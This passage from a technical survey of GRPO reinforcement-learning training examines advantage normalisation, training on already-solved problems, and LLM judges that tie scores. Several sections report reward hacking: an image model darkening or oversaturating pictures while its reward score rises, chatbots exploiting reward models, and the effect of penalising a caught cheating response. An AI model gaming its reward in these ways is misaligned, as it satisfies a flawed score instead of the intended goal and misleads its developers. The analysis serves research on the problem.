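|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the group's standard deviation | 97.2 | 87.1 | 58.3 |
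| Divide by the whole batch's standard deviation | 96.1 | 85.3 | 55.7 |
| No division | 95.1 | 84.2 | 54.1 |

Dividing by the group's own spread did best each time, scoring 2.1 to 4.2 points higher than no division. On the easy problems, the failure rate was 2.8% with this division and 4.9% without it, a difference in the direction the calculation above predicts.

The benefit disappeared when the model could already solve most of its training problems. A 7-billion-parameter model started with 68% of them right. Its average over late checkpoints, at steps 400, 450 and 500, was 85.9% with the division and 86.1% without, a difference well within the variation between seeds. Ge and colleagues give the 1.5-to-1 limit as one reason. Another is that only a few, similar problems still produced mixed groups, so there was little to reweight. On a harder training set, the same model gained about 6 points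 on AMC, another American maths competition, but that was a single run on a small test.

Drawing problems in proportion to a running estimate of each one's standard deviation did help on the largely solved set. Training rarely returned to solved problems, and the same late average rose to 87.1%. Dividing by the standard deviation can't do this, because it has no effect on a group whose scores are all equal.

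### The case against dividing

Zichen Liu and colleagues objected that the division gives too much weight to problems that are very easy or very hard for the policy. They called this a question-level difficulty bias. If the aim is to raise the average success rate, the extra weight distorts that objective.

A second objection is that dividing by a small number makes training unstable. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of training techniques, tested this on Qwen3 models with eight answers per problem. On easy problems, nearly all the answers were soon correct, and the standard deviation of the rewards fell quickly. Removing the division made training steadier and the models more accurate. On hard problems, the spread stayed wide, and removing the division made little difference.

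However, that test removed a divisor computed over the whole batch, not the one GRPO computes for each group. A batch-wide divisor treats all problems alike, so it can't produce a difficulty bias, but it can change the size of every update as the batch saturates. With an average reward of 0.98, the batch's standard deviation is 0.14, and the one failure in a group of eight gets an advantage of −6.3 instead of GRPO's −2.65. The result is good evidence against dividing a saturated batch by its own spread, but weaker evidence against GRPO's rule.

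The same team then subtracted the group's mean and compared dividing by the group's spread with dividing by the whole batch's spread. Dividing by the batch's spread did better across two model sizes, and they recommend it as the more robust choice. They attribute its success to smaller gradients, which is plausible for hard problems but seems inconsistent with the figures for a nearly saturated batch. Ge and colleagues found that dividing by the group's spread did better, by 1.1 to 2.6 points. Both teams used groups of eight and drew easy problems from GSM8K, but their models and learning rates differed, and neither paper shows which difference matters.

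Noise in the rewards gives a more general reason for caution. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, treat each reward as a true value for the output plus a random error with variance σ². Let V be the total variance of the rewards for a prompt, including the error. After the division, the average squared error of the estimated gradient is at least

(1/G) · (σ²/V) · E‖∇log π(y)‖²

The important quantity is σ²/V, the share of the variance that is noise. Suppose a judge's scores vary at random with a standard deviation of 0.01. While the true quality of the outputs has a standard deviation of 0.3, noise makes up about 0.1% of the variance. When the true spread has shrunk to 0.01, noise makes up half of the variance, but the advantages are as large as before because they are divided by the spread of scores.

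Without the division, that group would count for less relative to groups with real differences, but its scores would be no more informative, because dividing signal and noise by the same number leaves their ratio unchanged. With an exact checker, σ is zero, so the bound gives no reason to avoid the division.

*RAGEN-2* also compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO on four tasks, and GRPO, which keeps the division, did better on average. Without prompt filtering, a 3-billion-parameter model reached an average peak success rate of 67.5% under GRPO and 55.8% under Dr. GRPO. Nearly all of the gap comes from FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into holes, where the rates were 70.9% and 23.2%. The two methods were within one percentage point of each other on the other three tasks. FrozenLake gives a reward only for reaching the goal. The division may explain the gap because it enlarges the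 updates from rare successes as well as rare failures, but the experiment does not test this.

Based on these results, dividing by the spread is a modest and sometimes useful reweighting when an exact checker scores small groups. Most of the danger comes from using it on graded scores from a fallible scorer, because the scaling factor then has no upper limit and the smallest gaps between scores are the least reliable.

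### Pictures with nearly equal scores

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides an example from image generation. Its policy is FLUX.1-dev, a model that turns a text prompt into a picture by removing noise step by step. For each prompt, it produced eight pictures from the same starting noise, and a reward model scored them.

Scores for pictures made this way were tightly clustered because the pictures look alike, not because the scale has a ceiling. GRPO's divisor is small in either case. Dividing by it turns tiny gaps in score into large advantages, which the team calls "illusory advantage", and the policy learns whatever the reward model scores slightly higher.

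When the reward model was UnifiedReward, the score kept rising while the pictures became unnaturally dark. With HPSv2, the pictures became garishly oversaturated, and their quality collapsed at around step 160 although the score kept rising. HPSv2's scores were more tightly clustered than UnifiedReward's, and the pictures deteriorated sooner with it, which fits the explanation.

Pref-GRPO replaces the score with a win rate. A different model, built to compare pictures, looks at every pair in the group and picks the better one. The reward for a picture is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

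w = (number of wins)/(G − 1)

GRPO then normalizes the win rates as usual. If the comparisons put eight pictures in a consistent order, the win rates are 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1. Their mean is always 0.5 and their standard deviation 0.33, so the reward can't saturate however good the pictures become. The reward curve also no longer shows improvement, because each picture is compared only with others from the same policy.

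Wang and colleagues trained on 5,000 prompts and tested on 600 others. They used another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to check whether each picture contained what its prompt specified. They also used GenEval, an existing test of the same ability, and an aesthetic scorer that was not part of training.

| Reward used in training | Their benchmark (%) | GenEval (%) | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
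| None (original FLUX.1-dev) | 61.3 | 62.9 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 score | 58.8 | 59.3 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward score | 63.6 | 67.3 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward scores turned into win rates | 64.3 | 68.1 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from the comparison model (Pref-GRPO) | 69.5 | 70.5 | 6.52 |

Pref-GRPO had the best results on every measure and beat the UnifiedReward score by about 12 points on prompts that involve logical reasoning or written text. Reversing 10% of the comparisons at random during training lowered the benchmark score only from 69.5 to 67.9. The comparisons take more computing because eight pictures make 28 pairs to judge. In a timing test, they raised the time spent on rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per step.

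The aesthetic scores are somewhat suspect. The model trained on HPSv2 scored higher than the original on the aesthetic scorer and two others, none of which were used in training, even though reward hacking had made its pictures visibly oversaturated.

The fourth row of the table is a control that keeps UnifiedReward as the scorer and changes only the form of the reward, so that a picture wins a comparison if its score is higher. That change accounts for 0.7 of Pref-GRPO's 5.8-point lead on the benchmark. The other 5.1 points came with the switch to the comparison model, so most of the measured gain seems to come from a better scorer. However, the control also greatly reduced the drift towards dark pictures, which is the stronger evidence for win rates themselves.

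The reason they reduced it is less clear. Wang and colleagues credit the larger spread of win rates within a group, but GRPO divides by that spread, which cancels the increase. If a tie counts as half a win, the summaries that scored 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99 have win rates of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. These normalize to −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, as the scores did. A consistent ranking of nearly identical pictures still produces full-sized advantages, whether or not the ranking reflects a real difference in quality.

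Win rates limit how large an advantage one picture can get. In a group of eight, a picture whose raw score is far above the rest can get an advantage of up to 2.65, while with win rates the top picture in a consistent ranking gets 1.53. If the darkest picture in a group often scored far above the rest, win rates would have reduced its effect on the policy. The paper does not report how often the darkest picture scored that far above the others.

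The team also doesn't report a run that keeps the scores and drops only the division, which would be the most direct test of the illusory advantage. Chatbots trained with PPO also learned to exploit their reward models, without any division by a group's spread, so some of the deterioration might have happened anyway. The team argues that shrinking or clipping the advantages would only slow the drift, because the policy would still be optimizing an unreliable score.

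### Penalties of any size

The figure of 2.65 is a limit on every advantage in a group of eight. Suppose a developer catches one response cheating and gives it a penalty of −M, while the other seven responses score 0. The mean is −M/8 and the standard deviation is M√7/8. The cheat's advantage is

(−M + M/8)/(M√7/8) = −√7 ≈ −2.65

and M has cancelled. In general no advantage can fall outside the range from −√(G − 1) to +√(G − 1). Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, prove that a response's advantage approaches the lower limit as its penalty grows, while the advantages of all the others approach the same small positive number. (They compute the standard deviation with G − 1 in place of G, which makes the limit −2.47 for eight responses.)

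The second effect is more harmful. For example, a group might contain four right answers that score 1, three wrong answers that score 0, and one cheating answer whose reward the developer can set.

| Reward for the cheat | Advantage of the cheat | Advantage of a wrong answer | Advantage of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| −1 | −1.98 | −0.54 | +0.90 |
| −10 | −2.62 | +0.21 | +0.50 |
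| −1,000 | −2.65 | +0.376 | +0.379 |

Raising the penalty from 10 to 1,000 hardly changes how strongly the update discourages cheating, but it nearly erases the difference between right and wrong answers because it increases the divisor for the whole group. With a penalty of 1,000, the update reinforces wrong answers almost as strongly as right ones, and it would do the same for a second cheat that the developer had failed to catch.

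## Training on problems the model already solves

Dividing by the spread of scores cannot produce a learning signal from a group whose scores are all equal, and filtering discards such groups. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning on language models, recommends logging the share of these groups from the first step, because fewer prompts remain useful as a model improves. Several teams have tried to keep training on the solved problems instead. Their results depend largely on whether they found real failures to learn from or only changed the numbers that go into the update.

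### Starting from a wrong opening

To look for real failures, Kim and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each of the 7,500 MATH training problems from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model got 82.6% of the answers right.

| Right answers out of 128 | Number of problems |
|---|---|
| 128 | 2,455 |
| 121 to 127 | 2,147 |
| 120 or fewer | 2,898 |

They set the cutoff at 120 right answers out of 128 because they trained with groups of 16, and a problem the model solves 15 times out of 16 produces one wrong answer per group on average. At 125 out of 128, only about a third of groups contain a wrong answer.

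Their method, failure-prefix conditioning, works on the 2,147 problems in the middle row:

1. Take one of the model's wrong solutions to the problem.
2. Cut it off after 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of its length.
3. Let the model finish each of these openings 32 times, and record how often it still reaches the right answer.
4. Keep the opening with a success rate closest to 50%.
5. Train on the problem followed by that opening, with the usual reward for the final answer.

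A wrong solution to 17 × 6 might begin by splitting the product into 10 × 6 and 7 × 6 and writing 60 + 48. The model can then correct 48 to 42 and reach 102, or carry on to 108. A group of 16 continuations will almost always contain both right and wrong answers. The team trained with Dr. GRPO, whose multiplier is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so moving p from 125 in 128 to one half makes the update about eleven times as large.

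They tested the trained models on five sets of competition problems, with 32 answers per question.

| Training data | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 40.6 |
| All 7,500 MATH problems | 40.9 |
| The 2,147 rarely failed problems, as they stand | 40.7 |
| 2,147 new problems of medium difficulty | 44.0 |
| The 2,147 rarely failed problems, from wrong openings | 44.5 |

Ordinary training on the rarely failed problems achieved almost nothing, while training on the same problems with wrong openings (failure-prefix conditioning) added 3.9 points. The comparison with training on new problems is closer to a tie than it appears in the table. The new problems came from a harder collection, and the model solved them about half the time. Harder problems need longer answers, but training cut answers off at 8,000 tokens. Training on the new problems reached 44.4 with a 12,000-token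 limit, and failure-prefix conditioning reached 44.3 when the opening counted towards the 8,000 tokens.

The exact target success rate made little difference. Targets of 25% and 75% gave scores of 44.2 and 43.9, and cutting every wrong solution in half gave 44.3. Cutting in half also skips steps 2 to 4, which used 1.94 billion tokens. Finding the rare failures used another 3.32 billion. Kim and colleagues calculate that this search would need only 0.64 billion if sampling stopped at a problem's first wrong answer and continued past 16 attempts only when all 16 were right.

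It is unclear why adding the 2,898 less-solved problems to the wrong openings lowered the average from 44.5 to 42.3, even though training on those problems alone raised the starting model's average to 41.7. The team suspects that many of the added problems became saturated during training. Another possible reason is that wrong openings made up only 43% of the mixture, so the model saw fewer of them in a run of the same length.

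### The cost of learning to recover

Training from wrong openings also changed how the models treat their own earlier steps. For 131 test questions, Kim and colleagues gave each model the first 30% of one of its own solutions, either wrong or right, and let it continue.

| Accuracy (%) by training data | No opening | After a wrong opening | After a right opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.3 | 38.3 | 70.3 |
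| Rarely failed problems | 51.9 | 38.8 | 68.4 |
| New medium problems | 53.1 | 36.2 | 72.2 |
| Rarely failed, from wrong openings | 53.4 | 46.9 | 65.5 |

The model trained on wrong openings lost 6.5 points after a bad start, about half as much as the starting model, but it also gained only 12.1 points from a good start, compared with the starting model's 20.0. It may have learned to rely less on earlier text, which would explain both changes. Every opening in its training data had led to a wrong answer, so relying less on the opening always helped. Each model continued its own mistakes in this test, so some of the difference may come from where in a solution each model tends to go wrong.

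Performance levelled off after 600 training steps. The team then sampled 128 new answers per problem, found 2,124 problems with one to seven failures, and trained on new openings for another 600 steps. The average rose from 44.5 to 45.0, while continuing with the old openings brought no improvement. These figures are the highest points on each curve, so a half-point gain is weak evidence of improvement.

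The method leaves out the 2,455 problems that the model solved in all 128 attempts, because they have no wrong solution to cut. The model must still fail occasionally on some of these problems, since a model that fails 2% of the time gets 128 answers in a row right about one time in 13.

### Wrong solutions on request

In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained only on about 4,300 MATH problems that a model had solved in all eight attempts. They changed one stage of GRPO at a time: the problems, the rollouts, the reward or the advantage. The scores below are averages over eight tests of mathematics, science, logic and instruction following, for two sizes of Qwen3.

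| Change | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.1 | 35.8 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| Data: irrelevant information added | 28.0 | 39.3 |
| Data: problem rephrased | 27.4 | 37.4 |
| Rollouts: more random sampling | 29.7 | 38.0 |
| Rollouts: two deliberately wrong solutions | 31.5 | 41.2 |
| Reward: reward model's score added | 29.6 | 40.2 |
| Reward: judge's score for reasoning added | 30.0 | 38.2 |
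| Reward: judge's score for originality added | 28.0 | 35.1 |
| Advantage: two zeros added to the group | 29.2 | 32.9 |
| Advantage: three zeros added to the group | 30.7 | 35.9 |

Ordinary GRPO still gained 3 points on the larger model, so the model could still learn from the selected problems. Eight correct answers out of eight are weak evidence of mastery, since a problem that the model solves only 90% of the time would pass that test 43% of the time. The gain came mainly from two years of AIME, where accuracy rose from 19.6% to 32.0% and from 13.1% to 27.4%. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, accuracy fell from 38.9% to 31.3%.

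Deliberately wrong solutions, which the paper calls negative rollouts, did best on both models. For a solved problem, the policy writes six of the eight solutions as usual. For the other two, the prompt includes an added instruction to reason like a student with one plausible misconception, without mentioning it, and to finish with a wrong answer. The group then has six rewards of 1 and two of 0, which gives the same advantages as the first example with 17 × 6, +0.58 and −1.73. Unlike the openings that Kim and colleagues used, these are mistakes the policy makes on request, so they may not resemble its usual ones. But the method works even on problems for which sampling produces no natural failure.

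On the smaller model, the gain persisted across three runs, with an average score of 32.0 against 29.4 for GRPO, and the weakest run with negative rollouts scored higher than the strongest GRPO run. The result for the 4-billion-parameter model comes from one run. The evidence from Llama-3.1-8B is weaker. The average rose from 25.0 under GRPO to 25.6, but scores fell on five of the eight tests, and much of the rise came from AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions. Negative rollouts also helped when solved problems made up only part of the training data. With 40% solved problems, they raised the average from 38.0 to 39.8.

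Sampling unlikely tokens more often was less reliable. In *Too Correct to Learn*, Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) generate half of each group by choosing evenly among the tokens the model considers likely, instead of in proportion to their probabilities. The rewards vary only if that half succeeds at a different rate from the other. After training on the whole MATH set, Qwen3-4B scored 41.7% on AIME 2025 with this method, against 26.6% with GRPO. When Yang and colleagues trained the same model only on problems it already solved, it scored 10.7% on that test with this method, against 27.4% with GRPO. The full MATH set also contains problems the model often fails, where unusual sampling can produce right answers, so the original gain may not have come from the problems it already solved.

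### Same rewards, different text

Yang and colleagues also compared three ways of writing the wrong solutions. All three add rewards of 0 to a solved group and so produce non-zero advantages.

| Wrong solutions in the group | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary GRPO) | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| A right solution with only the final answer changed | 27.7 | 33.4 |
| A partial solution continued towards a chosen wrong answer | 30.3 | 37.3 |
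| A wrong solution written from the start | 31.5 | 41.2 |

Changing only the final answer hurt performance. On AIME 2025, the larger model fell to 4.0%, below the 13.1% it had scored before any training. An altered rollout consists almost entirely of correct reasoning, but GRPO gives every token in it the same negative advantage. If all eight rollouts shared the same reasoning and two had altered answers, the six positive advantages on that reasoning (6 × 0.58) would exactly cancel the two negative ones (2 × 1.73), and the update would affect only the final answer. When the reasoning differs between rollouts, the update makes the correct steps specific to the altered solutions less likely.

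### Zeros with nothing behind them

Zero-padding goes further and adds zeros to the list of rewards without any text to go with them. With G right answers and k zeros, the mean becomes G/(G + k) and the standard deviation √(Gk)/(G + k). Each right answer therefore gets the advantage

(1 − G/(G + k)) / (√(Gk)/(G + k)) = √(k/G)

For eight rollouts and two zeros, this is 0.5. Yang and colleagues use a slightly different formula for the standard deviation, which gives 0.47. The advantage is no longer zero, but it is the same for all eight solutions, so it does not reinforce any one more than the others.

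If the policy always solves the problem, this update averages to zero, for the same reason that a baseline drops out of the policy gradient, but any single group of rollouts still changes the policy. Suppose the model has two equally good ways to solve a problem and uses each half the time. If five of eight rollouts use the first and three use the second, the update makes the first more likely only because it was sampled more often. These chance imbalances can add up over many updates, and the model may end up using only one of the two.

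When the policy sometimes fails, rewarding right answers also raises its success rate p, because, as *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* proves, the average gradient over those answers is ∇log p. In the single-choice model used earlier for the speed of learning, this gradient equals the failure rate q, and two zeros add a signal of about 0.5q. Ordinary GRPO with groups of eight already gets about 2.65q from the occasional group that contains a failure. The zeros therefore increase the signal by roughly a fifth, but they also make every solved group add noise.

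On the larger model, all five versions of zero-padding scored below GRPO's 38.7. One zero gave 36.6, two gave 32.9, three gave 35.9, eight gave 32.4, and a random number of zeros gave 34.5. Three of these scores are below the untrained model's. On the smaller model, two zeros gave 29.2, which is within the range of the three GRPO runs, and three zeros gave 30.7, about a point above the best of them. The paper doesn't explain why zero-padding did better relative to GRPO on the smaller model.

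### Credit for uncertain tokens

Two other methods also reward every answer in a solved group, and both report gains. RL-ZVP, the method that Le and colleagues proposed, gives each token its own advantage according to its entropy,

H = −Σ π(v) · log π(v)

where the sum runs over every token v the policy could have written at that point. H is near zero when the policy is almost sure of the next token and large when many are plausible. If all the answers in a group are right, a token's advantage is 0.1 × H. If all are wrong, it is −0.1 × (the highest H in that answer − H), so the most uncertain tokens get the mildest penalty. Mixed groups follow ordinary GRPO. The idea is to reinforce the points where a solution could have taken another path, and leave routine text alone.

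RL-ZVP beat GRPO by an average of 2.8 points across six maths tests on a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, and by 5.2 points on one with 8 billion. Early in the larger model's run, nearly all the groups whose answers earned identical rewards contained only wrong answers. Tests on the smaller model, averaged over three benchmarks, measured the effects of all-correct and all-wrong groups separately.

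| Silent groups used | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 46.8 |
| Only all-correct groups | 47.8 |
| Only all-wrong groups | 47.3 |
| Both | 49.9 |
| Both, with +1 or −1 for every token | 46.9 |

Used alone, all-correct groups added one point. In the last row, a uniform reward for being right gained practically nothing, which agrees with the zero-padding result. But this row does not cleanly test the entropy weighting, because an advantage of 1 on every token is also far larger than 0.1 × H usually is.

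The argument about averages also applies to entropy weighting. A token's entropy depends only on the text before it, so it acts like a baseline. For a policy that is always right, the weighted gradients still average to zero, apart from small effects of answer length. The weighting changes how the useful signal and the noise are spread across tokens. The measured gain is also fragile. Halving the factor from 0.1 to 0.05 brought the average back to 46.8, while a factor of 0.001 gave 47.8. Le and colleagues picked the best checkpoint separately for each of these three benchmarks, which leaves more room for chance.

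### Virtual rewards

AVSPO, the method in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, is even closer to zero-padding. It monitors the share of silent groups and, when that share exceeds a moving threshold, adds K invented rewards to each silent group. K is G times the square root of the share, rounded up. For a solved group, the invented rewards are evenly spaced between 0 and 1. If G is 8 and five of the eight groups in a batch are silent, K is 7, the invented rewards are 7/8, 6/8 and so on down to 1/8, and each of the eight right answers gets an advantage of +0.77. Adding five zeros instead would give +0.79. For a group with all answers wrong, the invented rewards are small positive numbers, which give every answer the same negative advantage.

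Yet AVSPO beat GRPO by an average of 3.7 to 6.1 points on all six of the paper's models, which had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. In a set of five runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model, GRPO scored 58.6% on a test of 500 MATH problems. The score was 60.8% with virtual rewards applied only to all-correct groups, 63.2% with them applied only to all-wrong groups, and 67.2% with them applied to both.

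The difference in training problems probably explains much of the conflict with zero-padding. The AVSPO experiments used 500 problems that a small maths model had solved 30% to 50% of the time, and a policy can easily get eight right answers in a group on a problem it still fails fairly often. The useful push is proportional to the failure rate. In the single-choice model, an advantage of 0.77 gives a push of 0.15 at a success rate of 80% and 0.008 at 99%. Yang and colleagues chose problems closer to the 99% case. Running AVSPO on their problems would test this explanation.

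The GRPO runs in the AVSPO paper were also a weak baseline. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, GRPO training lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter maths model from 80.2% to 49.8% and the 14-billion one from 89.2% to 71.8%. AVSPO also lowered both scores, but by less, to 59.3% and 77.4%. The paper also reports that virtual rewards cut the share of all-correct groups from 15.2% to 4.2%. Reinforcing right answers should not make a model fail problems it already solves, so this count may include the virtual rewards. If so, the drop follows from the method's design.

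### Where the methods would matter most

A developer with a small model can usually find harder problems, and in the comparison by Kim and colleagues those worked just as well as wrong openings. Methods for reusing solved problems are needed more for the strongest models, which have fewer unsolved problems left to train on. But none of these teams trained a model with more than 14 billion parameters, and Kim and colleagues tested only one model, with 1.5 billion. All of them trained on mathematics, where a program can confirm that a wrong solution is wrong. Failure-prefix conditioning and negative rollouts both depend on that check. If the scorer gave a flawed answer full marks, that answer would get the same reward as the correct ones in its group, and the group would still provide no training signal.

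## AI judges that give several answers the same top score

A maths checker gives all right answers the same mark because it only tests whether they are correct. Essays, travel plans and chatbot replies have no such checker, so developers often ask another language model to grade them. These answers usually differ in quality, but the judge may give several the same high score, and training on those scores then can't favour the best of them.

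### About 20 marks on a 100-point scale

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured how often judges tie answers at the top score and what harm this does. The study took 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four answers to each from Llama models. GPT-5 scored each answer on its own, on a scale from 0 to 100. The study used a reference score supplied with the data as a proxy for true quality.

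As a judge, GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores. It gave equal scores to 66.5% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt, whereas the reference scores tied on 16.1%. In 99% of cases, at least two answers shared the top score.

The usual check on a judge, which is to correlate its scores with reference scores across all answers, would have missed this. GPT-5's correlation by that measure was 0.47, which looks acceptable, but among answers to the same prompt it was only 0.27. The overall correlation was higher because about three quarters of the variation in GPT-5's scores was between prompts. Some prompts drew weak answers from every model, and both the judge and the reference gave those answers low scores.

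Landesberg then let the judge pick the best of the four answers, with ties broken at random, and measured how much of the possible gain it captured:

recovery = (quality of judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of best answers − quality of random picks)

Recovery was 21%. The judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, when chance alone would give about 25%.

In an example from the paper, four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, and the judge gives all four its top score. The tie makes the choice random, so the expected quality is their average, 0.74, instead of the 0.90 a perfect choice would give, and recovery on this prompt is zero. The judge's overall correlation can still be high if it gives lower scores to answers on prompts where all the answers are poor.

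The loss depends heavily on the judge. On a shared sample of 500 prompts, recovery ranged from 18.6% with Llama-3.3-70B to 69.4% with GPT-5.2.

### Finer scales and direct comparisons

A scale from 0 to 100 has 101 possible scores, so the ties did not come from having too few scores to choose from. When Landesberg grouped the scores into 20 levels, the tie rate barely changed, from 65.1% to 65.2%, and recovery stayed at 20.7%.

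Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested a finer scale by asking judges to score answers from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 99. GPT-4o's ties rose slightly, from 17% to 20% of pairs, while those of the smaller Llama-3.1-8B fell from 35% to 24%. A likely reason for the small effect is that judges using the 99-point scale still give a few scores, such as 85 and 90, most often.

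Asking the judge to compare two answers helped more. Landesberg showed 7,000 pairs of answers to GPT-5 and asked which answer in each pair was better, with ties allowed.

| On the same 7,000 pairs | Ties | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 61.2% |

When GPT-5 gave two answers the same score but the reference had a preference, GPT-5's direct comparison of the answers agreed with the reference 78.5% of the time. GPT-5 could therefore detect many differences that its scores did not show. This agreement rate is somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer.

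With four answers to choose from, comparing them in pairs has given mixed results. Comparing only some of the pairs raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3% on 3,741 prompts. But comparing all six pairs lowered recovery in two small tests, from 26.2% to 12.3% with GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts and from 79.8% to 68.6% with GPT-5 on 40. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens as separate scoring. GPT-5's separate scores recovered 79.8% in the 40-prompt test but 21% in the main study, so the smaller test is a poor guide to the larger one.

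### What ties do to a group-relative update

Landesberg measured selection with a fixed judge and did not train a model, and ties affect training differently. Selection has to pick one answer, so any tie for the top score makes it worse. A GRPO update requires only some spread in the scores. If all four answers tie, the group provides no training signal. If only some of them tie, the group still trains the policy, but the ties distort the update.

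Suppose four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.40, and the judge gives them 95, 95, 95 and 80.

| True quality | Judge's score | Advantage from true quality | Advantage from judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 95 | +1.28 | +0.58 |
| 0.70 | 95 | +0.15 | +0.58 |
| 0.69 | 95 | +0.10 | +0.58 |
| 0.40 | 80 | −1.53 | −1.73 |

The update still discourages the worst answer, but it reinforces the two mediocre answers as strongly as the best one, and about four to six times as strongly as their quality warrants.

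Repeated over many updates, this favours whichever tied answer is more common. Take a policy that chooses from a fixed list of answers, where each answer a has its own parameter z(a) and its probability π(a) is proportional to exp(z(a)). Without GRPO's division, the expected update raises z(a) at the rate π(a) · (r(a) − m), where m is the mean reward. For two answers a and b with the same score r, the gap between their parameters therefore changes at the rate

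(π(a) − π(b)) · (r − m)

While the tied score r is above the mean m, training widens the gap between the more common answer and the rarer one. If the policy gives the mediocre answer 30% of the time and the better one 10%, the mediocre answer's lead grows. The gap stops widening once every output gets the top score, because r then equals m. In this simple model, ties therefore cause harm only before the reward saturates.

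### Scores that pile up at 0 and 9

*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) compared three judging formats on LunarLander, a game in which a simulated spacecraft tries to land on a pad. Two Gemini models read 2,046 written descriptions of how landing attempts continued from a given moment. They scored each description from 0 to 10, ranked all the descriptions in a set, or compared two at a time. The game's own reward determined the correct order, and a tie counted as half right.

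| Judge | Separate scores | Ranking | Direct comparison | Ties in the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% | 50% |

Flash, the stronger model, ranked descriptions more accurately than Flash-Lite but scored them less accurately. It gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, together about half of the total, whereas its rankings tied only 2.7% of the time. The many 9s also show that a judge's scores can saturate below the highest mark on the scale.

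Ties explain only part of the difference. If each tie counts as half a correct answer, and half of the pairs are tied, Flash's scores must be right on about 61% of the remaining pairs to average 55.3%. Ranking was right on 65.7% of all pairs, including the difficult ones.

When two outcomes were nearly equal, accuracy was close to chance in every format, which limited what a policy could learn from comparisons. In a five-run pilot, Yu trained a policy only on Flash-Lite's rankings, with an added instruction to finish on the left half of the pad, which the game's reward ignores. The policy learned to do this, and 99% of the attempts that didn't crash ended on the left. But only 27% of attempts landed, compared with 92% when the rankings came from the true objective. Nearly all early attempts crash, and the judge picked the better of two similar crashes only 53% of the time.

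### Getting more from separate scores

The remedies differ greatly in cost. The table gives the number of judge calls for a group of eight answers.

| Method | Judge calls |
|---|---|
| One score per answer | 8 |
| Five scores per answer, averaged | 40 |
| Expected score from token probabilities | 8 |
| Every pair compared once | 28 |
| Seeded knockout tournament | 14 |
| One ranking of all eight | 1 |

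Averaging repeated scores can break ties with any judge whose scores vary from one call to the next. On 500 prompts, Landesberg scored each answer five times and used the average, which cut the share of prompts with a tie for the top score from 99% to 29%. Accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so many of the new distinctions probably had little to do with quality. Scoring again only when the top two scores were close gave 51.0% accuracy with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

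Averaging several scores reduces random error but not consistent biases, such as a preference for long answers. It can also give different scores to equally good answers. If a judge's scores for one answer have a standard deviation of 2 points, averages of five scores have a standard deviation of about 0.9. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so these random differences produce advantages as large as those from real differences in quality.

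The expected score gets a similar result from one call. Before a judge writes a number, it assigns a probability to each possible one. The usual method keeps only the most likely number, while the expected score is the average of all of them, weighted by probability:

expected score = Σ k · P(k)

Suppose a judge assigns a 60% probability to a score of 9 for each of two answers. The other 40% is on 8 for the first answer and on 10 for the second. If the judge writes its most likely score, both answers get 9, but their expected scores are 8.6 and 9.4. *TrustJudge* (2025) recommends using the expected score because keeping only the most likely score discards the judge's uncertainty.

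Wang and colleagues found that the expected score was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences, using the expected score raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% when it scored answers separately without first writing an explanation. On the pairs where GPT-4o's most likely scores tied, the expected score was right 72% of the time.

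The method works only if the judge's provider exposes token probabilities, and *Auditing the Judge* (2026) notes that one commercial service returns only the top 20. It also helps less when a judge reasons before scoring, because most of the probability is then usually on one number. For GPT-4o, reasoning cut the typical spread of the probabilities from about 10% of the scale to 4%. The expected score also still has a ceiling. It can reach 9.9 out of 10 only if nearly all the probability is on 10, so the best answers still get similar scores near the top. Wang and colleagues tested the method on preference datasets but did not use it to train a policy.

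### Comparing and ranking

Comparing every pair in a group of G answers takes G(G − 1)/2 calls to the judge, or 2,016 for a group of 64. *Think Before You Score* (2026), a study of image generation, instead scores each image separately during training so that larger groups are practical. It uses pairwise preferences only to train the scorer.

Judges also tend to favour an answer for its position in the pair, so careful evaluators show each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of judgements. Accuracy can depend on how the two results are combined. With Llama-3.1-8B, picking a winner in each order separately gave 56.7% accuracy on RewardBench, while adding the probabilities from both orders before picking a winner gave 73.1%.

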